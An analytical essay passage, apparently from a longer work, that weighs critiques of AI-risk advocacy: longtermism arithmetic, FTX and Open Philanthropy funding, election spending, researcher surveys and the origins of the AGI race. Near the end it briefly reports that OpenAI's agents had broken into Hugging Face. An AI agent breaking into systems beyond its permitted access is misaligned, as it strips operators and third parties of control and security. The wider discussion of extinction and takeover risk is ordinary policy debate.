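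Becker is right about Mars, and about exponential growth in general. But a trend can end after AI has already become dangerous, and the length of the tasks AI models can complete was still growing exponentially in November 2026. Anyone who relies on the trend ending has to explain why it should end soon.

Bender and Hanna go further in *The AI Con*. They treat those who promise an AI paradise and those who predict an AI apocalypse as two sides of one sales pitch, because both assume that chatbots are a step toward thinking machines. Bender and Hanna reject that assumption, and if they are right, both groups are wrong regardless of how they formed their views. Their rejection of it has become harder to defend, for the same reason as their comparison of language models to Magic 8 Balls.

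### Whether the argument needs longtermism

Gebru recalls that the person who first explained AI risk to her said preventing a hostile superintelligence was the most important thing to do, even if the chance of creating one was tiny, because so many people would live in the future. She thought that was ridiculous. Critics often treat this longtermist argument as the basic reason to worry about AI, which would mean that anyone who rejects longtermism can ignore the warnings.

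The arithmetic shows when the argument depends on longtermism. If a project reduces the chance of extinction by *r*, it saves 8 billion × *r* lives on average, counting only the roughly 8 billion people alive now. Bostrom once estimated that the accessible universe could hold 10^58 future digital people. If they count too, the project saves 10^58 × *r* lives on average.

| Reduction in the chance of extinction | Average lives saved, counting people alive now | Average lives saved, counting Bostrom's future people |
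|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 8 | 10^49 |
| One in a thousand | 8 million | 10^55 |
| One in a hundred | 80 million | 10^56 |

If the project cost a billion dollars and had a one-in-a-billion chance of success, the case for it would depend entirely on the value of future people. It would be a poor way to help anyone now alive, and Gebru would be right to prefer almost any other charity. If the chance were one in a hundred, it would be an extraordinary bargain even for someone who didn't care about future generations.

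Advocates mostly make arguments of the second kind. Evan Hubinger put the chance of catastrophe within a decade above 10%, and most people now alive would still be alive then. Brennan points out that hardly anyone has reorganized their life around a one-in-a-billion risk. Longtermists began studying AI early partly because it once seemed far away, as the reader who objected to Schneier and Sanders's remarks about Musk also observed. But people who expect human-level AI within ten years have ordinary reasons to worry.

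Brennan therefore concludes that the real disagreement with Torres concerns facts, and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". That is true of whether AI is dangerous, but philosophy does affect how much people should give up to reduce the danger. Suppose, purely for illustration, that advanced AI would prevent a quarter of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year. A ten-year delay would then mean about 150 million more deaths. Someone who counted only people alive now should accept the delay if it cut the risk of extinction by about two percentage points, but not by one. A longtermist, who also counts future generations, would accept it for a much smaller reduction in risk. Two people could therefore agree completely about the technology and still disagree about a pause.

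### Which dangers get studied

The critics' best answer is that a worldview can be influential without being a cult, and can distort research even if the danger it emphasizes is real. People decide what to study and whom to hire partly by what they already find plausible.

Greenwood (2026) makes this point with an analogy to drones in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*. Governments asked aviation experts to study realistic accidents, such as a drone hitting a passenger jet. Greenwood imagines them instead paying bloggers and new graduates vast sums to consider superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones into people. The joke assumes that the danger from AI is as silly as the dogs, which is the point in dispute. But even if the danger is serious, the worry about expertise remains, because people who are good at imagining superintelligence may know little about how hospitals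 or power grids fail.

The journal issue that contained the TESCREAL paper also included research on how this happens, by Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the culture of AI safety, and her colleagues. They described a community that recruits and trains its members through web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions. The issue's editors discuss it with Ahmed and Torres in Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Someone who enters the field this way will probably learn which problems count as important before doing any research. The same is true of most academic fields, but older ones usually have more rival schools and more outside reviewers. Most of the AI experts in Field's survey had never heard of instrumental convergence, so many potential critics of the community did not know one of its central ideas.

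Britain is an example of how such a community can gain influence. In 2023 the government's new Frontier AI Taskforce recruited researchers with experience at companies such as Google DeepMind and at nonprofits concerned with catastrophic risk, including the Center for AI Safety. Around the same time, the government quietly disbanded its independent advisory board on data and AI ethics. Bareis and Ackerl argue that the narrative of catastrophic AI is already creating political "lock-in", in which early decisions become hard to reverse. An institute with a budget and specialist staff is more likely to last than a statement in a speech. The evidence on legislation is weaker, since most American state AI laws have dealt with present harms.

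A shared worldview may also narrow the remedies people consider. If everyone in a debate assumes that somebody will build AGI, they naturally ask who should build it first, and "nobody" sounds naive. *Creating certainty where there is none*, by Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, examines how prominent technology commentators turn AI into a concept that mobilizes people politically. Maréchal complains that the public now hears, as settled fact, that AI will transform everything and that people can only adapt.

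This criticism fits the frontier companies better than it fits many independent advocates. The March 2023 letter asked for a pause and for legal liability when AI causes harm. It did not suggest that developers give up on general systems, or that governments develop AI, as Schneier and Sanders did. But in 2025 Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the institute that published the letter, argued in *Keep the Future Human* that nobody should build AI that is at once highly autonomous, general and intelligent, and that companies should make controllable tools instead. Gebru and Torres had recommended something similar the year before.

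## The FTX collapse and the money behind AI safety

Concern about AI risk also spread because a few rich donors paid people to work on the problem. One of these donors was Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and is now in prison for fraud. Critics still cite his crimes when they dismiss warnings about AI. Reporters and politicians have also examined Open Philanthropy, a much larger donor that had no part in the fraud.

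### Bankman-Fried and the Future Fund

Bankman-Fried was a student when William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, introduced him to "earning to give", taking a well-paid job to donate most of the income. He worked for the trading firm Jane Street, then started his own firm, Alameda Research, in 2017 and FTX in 2019. According to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022), published a month before the collapse, he founded FTX to build a fortune and give 99% of it away.

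In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation launched the FTX Future Fund to pay for work that might improve the far future, including AI safety and pandemic prevention. The philosopher William MacAskill advised it. The fund aimed to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, and had committed about $160 million by September.

That November, customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and FTX could not pay them. *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026) puts the shortfall in their accounts at $8 billion. Bankman-Fried had been spending customers' money on investments and political donations. The Future Fund's staff resigned the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and warned that the fund probably could not pay many of the grants it had promised. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy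 a year later, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

### What FTX paid and what came back

In December 2022 the New York Times reported that Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had given or invested more than $530 million in over 70 AI companies, laboratories, think tanks and researchers. But they spent $500 million of that on shares in Anthropic, which left roughly $30 million for all the other recipients.

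Some recipients gave money back. Within weeks of the collapse, the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, announced that it would return all $1.25 million it had received, because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed several of the main EA organizations, agreed in 2023 to pay the bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, the amount it had received from FTX in 2022. The estate also pursued the Center for AI Safety, which had received $6.5 million between May and September 2022, and asked a court to order the center to hand over its records. There seems to be no public total for what AI safety groups repaid.

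The Anthropic shares turned out far better than the rest of FTX's business. FTX bought 13.5% of the company in late 2021, and its share shrank as Anthropic raised more money. In March 2024 the estate sold two-thirds of its stake for $884 million. EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* reports that the estate received about $1.3 billion in all, some $800 million more than FTX paid. The $117.6 billion figure assumes that Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion and ignores the further dilution of the stake after 2024.

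Prosecutors had asked the judge to stop Bankman-Fried's lawyers from telling the jury what the shares were worth, according to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site. Making a profit with stolen money doesn't undo the theft, but the profit did help the victims. In February 2024 a lawyer for FTX called full repayment an "objective within reach", according to Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024). The estate later offered most customers more than their accounts had been worth on the day of the bankruptcy, but much less than their cryptocurrency would have been worth by then.

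### How critics used the collapse

Marc Andreessen named Bankman-Fried in June 2023 as one of the donors behind an apocalyptic cult. In November 2025 David Sacks argued that donors had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. Fortune (2025) reports that Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced more than $1 billion in spending on existential risk to a small group that included Bankman-Fried, Dustin Moskovitz and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn. If the Times's count is roughly right, Bankman-Fried's grants for AI made up about 3% of that billion.

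In March 2026 a committee called Think Big, part of the Leading the Future network, also used Bankman-Fried's name against Alex Bores, a state legislator running for Congress. Bores had written New York's RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to run safety checks and publish the results. Think Big sent Manhattan voters leaflets claiming that he had taken over $100,000 from Bankman-Fried's political network. TokenPost's *Think Big PAC Targets NY Congressional Candidate Alex Bores* says state filings confirm the figure. Grigera Naón (2026), in *The Industry That Shared SBF’s Donor Circles Is Now Using His Name*, points out that several people now active in the AI industry's own political campaign were in Bankman-Fried's donor circles in 2022.

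The columnist David Strom went furthest. In *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI* (Strom, 2026), he called the groups that favor AI regulation "a clan" whose independence is "entirely made up". He was right that FTX had supplied most of an early Anthropic funding round. But FTX's $500 million is less than half a percent of the $141 billion Anthropic had raised by the time it filed to go public, and FTX's estate had sold its shares two years before that filing. Strom also predicted that AI would change the world "without destroying it", but gave no reason.

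### What follows from the fraud

Attacks like these usually claim that the money was stolen, that the man who gave it had bad ethics, and that what the recipients say about AI is therefore false.

The theft is documented, and it gave recipients a reason to return the money even if they had accepted it in good faith. It is fair to judge a group's honesty by whether it returned the money, but that does not show whether AI is dangerous.

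Bankman-Fried's ethics are more relevant because he justified his career with ideas that many AI safety advocates share. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a bet with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying this one. Bankman-Fried said he would take it in the pure hypothetical, and he did not rule out taking it repeatedly. Each round multiplies the average outcome by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so someone who cares only about averages never has a reason to stop. After ten rounds the average is 22% higher, but the chance that anything is left is about one in 840.

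That is a good reason to distrust anyone who maximizes averages without limit, including a longtermist who would sacrifice a great deal for a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction. But most advocates object to risking everything for a larger prize, as Bankman-Fried did, and fear that AI companies are doing something similar. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he thought AI companies were making such a bet.

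The claim that recipients must be wrong about AI does not follow from either of the others. FTX's grants arrived in 2022, long after Omohundro and Bostrom had argued that AI could be dangerous, and many people who accept their argument never received a grant. Tainted money also reaches both sides of the dispute. Grigera Naón lists the Ford Foundation among the buyers of FTX's Anthropic shares, and Ford funds the Algorithmic Justice League's campaign against biased AI. That connection is not evidence against the League's claim that facial recognition works less well on some people than on others.

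Voters in Manhattan had a somewhat better reason to care about Bores's donors than someone judging the RAISE Act, who can read the law itself. The voters were deciding whether to trust Bores with future decisions.

### What effective altruists changed and admitted

On the day of the bankruptcy, MacAskill wrote that the movement had long stressed honesty and respect for ordinary moral limits, and that if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' funds, he must have thought these principles did not apply to him. Two months earlier, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had warned that trying to maximize any single thing is dangerous.

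Time reported in March 2023 that Bankman-Fried's former colleagues at Alameda had warned several of the movement's leaders years earlier that he was dishonest and unfit to run a company. Effective Ventures hired a law firm to investigate and later said the firm had found no evidence that anyone at the charity knew of the fraud. The charity replaced much of its leadership and began turning its projects into independent organizations, so that trouble in one would be less likely to bring down the others.

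Rebecca Kagan, who had resigned from the charity's American board, wrote in 2024 that some leaders had ignored warning signs, promoted Bankman-Fried as a good person and then shown little interest in reform. If she is right, people who warn others about unlikely disasters failed to act on a likelier one in their own circle, which counts against their judgment of character and their ability to police a donor. The failure matters for AI safety because the field lost one large donor and then depended even more on another.

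### Open Philanthropy's fellows in Congress

In October 2023 the Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon found that Open Philanthropy, which was funded by that other donor, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks (*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, 2023). He introduced effective altruism as a movement that Bankman-Fried had made famous, although Bankman-Fried had nothing to do with the fellowships.

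The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022 and given nearly $3 million for its first fellows. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay people who work in government. Three senators who led the work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth, Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licenses for advanced AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI.

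Open Philanthropy had also given the think tank RAND $15.5 million that spring for research on AI and biosecurity. A RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, sent out a detailed plan for licensing AI and wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers. He asked the recipients to keep the document and his name "off the public internet". RAND said he did so because the plan was unfinished. In December, Politico reported that RAND had also helped draft part of President Biden's executive order on AI.

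Two critics quoted in the October article, the Berkeley AI researcher Deborah Raji and the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, thought the network would draw Congress's attention away from present harms. Venkatasubramanian feared that lawmakers would legislate on AI only once before losing interest.

The other complaint was about conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy had made its grant to OpenAI in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021, and the foundation had close staff and family ties to Anthropic. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, said that fellows should not work on subjects their funders have an interest in. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from".

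Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, answered that the OpenAI grant had paid for safety work and bought no shares. He said the foundation had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and that rules for frontier models would cost OpenAI and Anthropic more than anyone else. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said that the program pursued no policy goals, did not screen applicants for beliefs about AI risk and did not send fellows to particular offices. He and Levine pointed out that other organizations, such as TechCongress, also pay for fellows, and Zwetsloot said Congress needs them because it is short of technical staff.

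Moskovitz's promise removes most of his personal reason to favor Anthropic, though his foundation would still have more to spend if the company did well. Zwetsloot's statement about screening is hard to reconcile with a document that Bordelon found, in which Open Philanthropy said in 2022 that the program would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. But Open Philanthropy also said in the document that it valued "ideological diversity" and expected no particular worldview. Neither organization would say how much of Horizon's current budget came from Open Philanthropy.

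Others also repeated the claims less carefully. Lazzaro (2023), summarizing the article for Fortune four days later, wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". Horizon listed its fellows and their previous jobs on its website, so "covertly" describes Alstott's plan much better than it does the fellowships.

The article did not show that any fellow had changed a bill to help OpenAI or Anthropic. Raji worried that licenses would entrench the two companies, but an Anthropic founder had publicly opposed licensing that June.

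### Subpoenas and the attacks of 2025 and 2026

In 2025, while OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit from Elon Musk over its plan to become a more conventional company, it began looking into who funded its critics. Its lawyers subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, several of which had opposed the plan. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, a small group that had campaigned for California's SB 53, said that a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena to his home during dinner. The lawyers wanted his private messages about the bill and information about Musk.

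OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had supported Musk's side in a court filing, and that it was reasonable to ask who was funding the group. The question was legitimate, since secret money from a rival would have been relevant to the case. Encode said Musk had not funded it. But messages about a state safety law had little to do with Musk's lawsuit, and defending against a subpoena is expensive for a group with a handful of employees. Even Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

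That November Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, a name it said suited its growing work for donors other than Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The attacks continued after the change. In September 2026 the Washington Examiner published *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), and senior Pentagon officials publicly denounced effective altruism. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) interpreted the campaign as an attempt to discredit worry about AI before it could lead to legislation. It also cited a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, so the worry extends far beyond people paid by foundations.

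Some critics have made the sums sound larger than they are. The Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* describes a political and philanthropic network of effective altruists and people connected with Anthropic. By the report's own account, the network has spent $5.9 billion, and the remaining $37.8 billion, 86% of the total, has only been promised.

### Safety money and industry money

The two sides' spending is hard to compare, because philanthropists mostly pay for research, while companies mostly report what they spend on lobbying. The figures for 2023, the year of Politico's investigation, give a rough idea of scale.

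| Spending in 2023 | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's grants for AI safety | about $46 million | Technical research as well as policy |
| Meta's federal lobbying | about $19 million | Every subject Meta lobbied on |
| Federal lobbying by all organizations that lobbied on AI | about $957 million | Every subject they lobbied on |

The last figure comes from OpenSecrets, which tracks political money, and it greatly overstates spending on AI because it includes any lobbying those organizations did on taxes, trade or health care. Still, a single company spent about 40% as much on lobbying as the largest AI safety donor spent on the whole field. Raji told Politico that Open Philanthropy's network far outgunned critics like her. It may have outgunned civil rights groups, but it didn't outgun the technology industry.

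Election spending is easier to compare, and by 2026 it no longer matched the picture of a few worried nonprofits facing a rich industry. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reported that by late June committees favoring AI safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on that year's races, compared with $22 million by those favoring lighter rules. In Bores's race, she counted $19 million supporting him and $8 million from Leading the Future opposing him. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, gives a lower total of $21.3 million for that race, probably because he counted only the two main networks.

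Bores lost, and the winner, Micah Lasher, promised to pursue much the same rules on AI. By October, safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million nationally, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). Curi adds that Greg Brockman of OpenAI had withdrawn a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because of a revolt among OpenAI's staff. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) notes that the network reported no new donations in the third quarter.

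Some of the safety side's money came from Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, the main network opposing Leading the Future. Anthropic made a larger gift to a related nonprofit, on the condition that it not be used for elections. Critics are therefore correct that an AI company is helping to pay for the campaign to regulate AI. Other donors had different reasons. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and belongs to New York's EA community, told Curi that he started giving because he feared Leading the Future would scare politicians into silence.

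### When funding is a fair reason for suspicion

Secrecy is the clearest case. A senator's staff can't allow for the influence of a fellow's sponsor if they don't know who it is, as when a proposal arrives with a request to keep its author's name off the internet. The same standard applies to opponents of regulation. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog says this broke donor disclosure rules.

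Disclosure does not solve every problem, because a donor can shape a debate without hiding anything or changing anyone's mind. Suppose 100 equally good experts are evenly split over whether AI threatens humanity, and a foundation pays 20 of the worried ones and 2 of the others to move to Washington. A senator who consults all 22 will find 91% of them worried. All of them may be honest, and their arguments are as good as before, but the senator will badly misjudge what experts as a whole think. These numbers are invented, but Venkatasubramanian's complaint about planting people in various places describes the same process.

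The remedy is to ask people the donor did not select. In the 2024 survey, many AI researchers, most of them academics, reported similar fears, which suggests that the worried experts in Washington were less unusual than their critics supposed. The survey does not show whether Congress should have spent its time on those experts' concerns or on Raji's.

A newer reason for suspicion is that the field may come to depend on the companies it is supposed to watch. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects fortunes made in AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven founders say they will give away 80% of their shares. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes that independent scrutiny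 of frontier companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. Stan gives the example of OpenAI bringing in Redwood Research, a nonprofit with a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, to investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

Money of this kind gives a safety group a reason to criticize Anthropic less, and perhaps its competitors more. It gives the group much less reason to invent a danger that could lead governments to restrict the company and so reduce the value of its shares. EA donors' money may already have made some warnings quieter. Some campaigners for a pause in AI development complain that these donors won't fund public protest because they want to keep their influence inside the companies.

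## Company executives and independent advocates treated as one group

Campaigners for a pause and the executives whose companies they want to stop both say that AI could end humanity. Many critics therefore treat them as one group, and a charge that fits an executive spreads to everyone who shares the worry. The reasoning usually has three steps:

1. The head of a frontier company warns about extinction and stands to profit from the attention.
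2. Many other people give the same warning.
3. Therefore the warning is a sales pitch, whoever gives it.

The third step doesn't follow, because some of the other people have nothing to sell.

Some critics also confuse executives with the movement. Two days after Dario Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, the Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026) introduced him as "the effective altruist" and called him the most annoying chief executive in the country. Later that month, Kohout's *Will AI really lead to human extinction?* (2026) responded to the panic over Jacob Coxon's resignation by explaining the ideologies of the tech world, under a picture of Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Sam Altman. But Coxon had accused Altman's company of acting irresponsibly, and Thiel has publicly attacked Eliezer Yudkowsky for wanting to stop AI, so neither Altman nor Thiel is a good symbol of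 Coxon's warning.

Academics make the same mistake in milder language. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes many of the "doomers" as "the same people researching and building these systems day to day". That is true of Evan Hubinger at Anthropic, but not of Yudkowsky, who wants governments to shut down the large data centers where companies train their models.

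Other critics are more careful about whom they criticize. Karpf aimed his September 2026 criticism at Amodei alone. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race, was preparing to sell shares, and was boasting of a market worth $30 trillion. These points don't apply to professors, and he did not suggest that they did. Yann LeCun likewise distinguished the executives he accused of lobbying from the scientists he thought they were exploiting.

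### Six groups of people who warn

People who warn about AI have different employers, different financial interests and different demands. The table describes what is typical of each group.

| Group | Usual financial stake | Typical demand | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | Shares that may be worth billions | Outside evaluators, safety standards and an agreed slower pace | Dario Amodei, Anthropic |
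| Company safety staff | Salary, usually with shares | Government help to develop ways of slowing down | Anca Dragan, Google |
| Former staff | Sometimes shares they have kept | A public say in whether to build superintelligence | Jacob Coxon, formerly Anthropic |
| Academics | University salary, sometimes consulting or a startup | A pause and binding safety laws | Stuart Russell, Berkeley |
| Nonprofit researchers | Salary that depends on donors | A treaty to stop advanced AI | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
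| Campaigners | Salary that depends on donors, or none | No systems that are at once highly autonomous, general and intelligent | Anthony Aguirre, Future of Life Institute |

Some people belong in two rows of the table. Dan Hendrycks, for example, runs a nonprofit and advises Musk's company xAI. The table also leaves out executives who play down the risk, such as Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

Company executives and independent advocates have different stakes, and each stake supports a different suspicion. A campaigner paid by worried donors could lose her job if everyone stopped worrying, which gives her a reason to exaggerate. That accusation is different from the charge of marketing, and a critic who makes it needs evidence about her donors rather than about Anthropic's share price.

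### Where the groups clash

Executives and campaigners disagree most about whether anyone should build the technology. Amodei argued in his September essay that not building it would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. He said Anthropic had looked for a "middle way" and that progress would "still seem fast" even at the slower pace he wanted. Aguirre thinks nobody should build the kind of system Anthropic is working on.

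Executives and independent advocates also disagree about what is feasible. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they would prefer slower development but were concerned about whether an international agreement was feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). Yudkowsky thinks such an agreement is humanity's only hope. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Russell signed the call, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not.

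The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support international work on the tools that would make a deliberate slowdown possible, but they did not ask for the slowdown itself. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, went further in a personal comment, calling the competition a "deadly race" and writing that no company or country was willing to stop alone.

Independent advocates often criticize the companies for taking the danger too lightly. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute graded frontier companies on safety, and gave none better than a D for their plans to control superintelligent systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei keeps opening his essays with stories about AI's great potential, and asserts without argument that everything will turn out well if people do their jobs. Critics who call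 the warnings marketing think the companies exaggerate the danger, but Mowshowitz thinks they understate it, so he is unlikely to be helping them hype it.

### What AI researchers say in surveys

If worry about extinction came mainly from the companies, we would expect researchers who work elsewhere to worry much less. The best evidence on this comes from a survey that Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, have run four times since 2016. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the results of the 2024 survey, whose respondents had all published at a leading AI venue. Alexander cited the survey as evidence against a corporate plot, because most of the respondents were academics with no company affiliation.

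Grace and her colleagues asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, which is close to the usual definition of existential risk. More than half of respondents answered 10% or higher, and 72% thought AI safety research deserved higher priority.

A year earlier, 1,321 researchers had answered a version of the question with almost the same wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, which was higher because some respondents gave very large numbers. Concern may have grown by 2024, but AI Impacts used three versions of the question in 2023 and one of them already had a median of 10%, so different wording could explain some of the apparent increase.

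People who fear AI may be more likely to answer such a survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* addresses this concern mostly with figures from 2023, when 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers it contacted took part. The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid people to respond. About 95% of those who answered any questions finished the survey, so few quit on reaching the questions about extinction. Industry researchers and academics both had medians of at least 5%.

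AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate was also 5%. This is good evidence that the result was not caused by committed advocates volunteering in large numbers. But it also means many of the estimates came from people who had hardly considered the question.

Small changes in a question can also change the answers a great deal, which is another reason not to treat 5% or 10% as a measurement of the danger. In 2023 respondents gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When asked about full automation of every occupation, they put the even chance at 2116, although a machine that is better at every task could presumably do every job.

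Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the framing of the extinction question and discussed the survey alongside effective altruism's interest in speculative dangers. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, also objected to the framing. In the summer of 2024, they instead asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. Their final sample had 4,260 people, 77% of them in universities or research organizations.

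| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse, such as using AI for the wrong task | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Lost jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3% |

Only 9% of these researchers thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. AI Impacts considers the survey weaker than its own, partly because of the response rate, which AI Impacts puts at 4%. O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6%, counting the 7,595 people who started the survey out of 99,516 invited. The final sample of 4,260 people is about 4% of those invited.

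The two surveys don't contradict each other, because a researcher can think there is a 10% chance of extinction someday and still worry more about fraud this year. But many AI researchers don't seem to feel strongly about their 10% estimate. If more than half did, more than 3% would probably have named extinction as their greatest worry.

Still, most of the people who gave these estimates did not work for a company, so their fear is hard to explain by company profits. Neither survey can show that the danger is real, or that academics reached their views without hearing from executives first. Some academics also receive industry grants or hope for an industry job, so they are not completely independent. But Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers wanted to slow or stop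 frontier development, which would hurt the companies.

### Why critics see a single group

Critics have understandable reasons for grouping these people together. Executives and professors signed the same sentence about extinction in May 2023. Three years later, Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the employees' letter along with safety researchers such as Jan Leike and Boaz Barak. Someone who saw only the lists of signatories could easily conclude that everyone in the field shared the same opinion and interests.

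Many of the signatories have also known each other for years. Alexander cites a 62-page record of a 2013 conversation about strategy between Yudkowsky, Amodei and others, held before Amodei worked in technology. By 2017 Amodei and the researcher Paul Christiano made up OpenAI's entire safety team. When Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI that year, it disclosed that both men were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with its head, Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. She later co-founded Anthropic and became its president. Karnofsky, by then her husband, joined the company in 2025.

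Staff also move between the groups. Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, after complaining that OpenAI put products ahead of safety. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to start the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". A critic could reasonably call him either an industry insider because of his past or an independent researcher because he left.

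### Whether people who feared AI started the race

In a 2024 Salon article, *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, Émile Torres made the more serious accusation that people who feared AGI had done more than its enthusiasts to start the race to build it. Torres cited the early history of three companies as evidence.

In 2006 Yudkowsky, Thiel and the futurist Ray Kurzweil founded the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on the promise and dangers of AGI. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke there in 2010, shortly before they co-founded DeepMind. Hassabis went to Thiel's mansion to ask for money, and Thiel provided $1.85 million. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who also feared AI, invested in 2011, the same year Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century".

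Altman and Musk both warned about superhuman AI around the time they helped found OpenAI in 2015. Altman later wrote that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI", helped DeepMind find funding and was critical to the decision to start OpenAI. He joked that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it.

Anthropic also started with money from advocates. Tallinn led its first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and contributed $25 million himself. Two years later, an institute he had co-founded published the letter calling for a pause, and he signed it. Musk also signed, and announced xAI four months later.

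Torres compares these people to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then says the only way to avoid drowning is to make him captain. Torres concludes that governments should stop taking advice from rationalists and effective altruists.

The history is embarrassing for advocates. Several of them thought that somebody would build AGI anyway, so careful people should build it first, and this reasoning helped create the competition they now fear. That history is a good reason to be skeptical when the same people offer another plan that requires them to stay in the lead.

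Torres also thinks it plausible that there would be no race without the "doomers". That is much harder to believe, because Google, Facebook and Baidu were all investing heavily in AI by 2014 for ordinary commercial reasons, and in 2017 Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Without DeepMind and OpenAI, progress might have been slower and fewer companies might have made AGI their explicit goal, but companies would still have competed over AI. Some of Yudkowsky's influence also dates from when he was more of an enthusiast. The stated topics of a mailing list he started in 2001 included strategies to "accelerate the Singularity".

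The accusation doesn't fit everyone who warns of AI risk. Hinton and Bengio helped make modern AI possible, but they did so long before they became advocates. Torres also accepts that the race "does pose many dangers" and wants it to stop, which is closer to Yudkowsky's position than to anything Altman has proposed.

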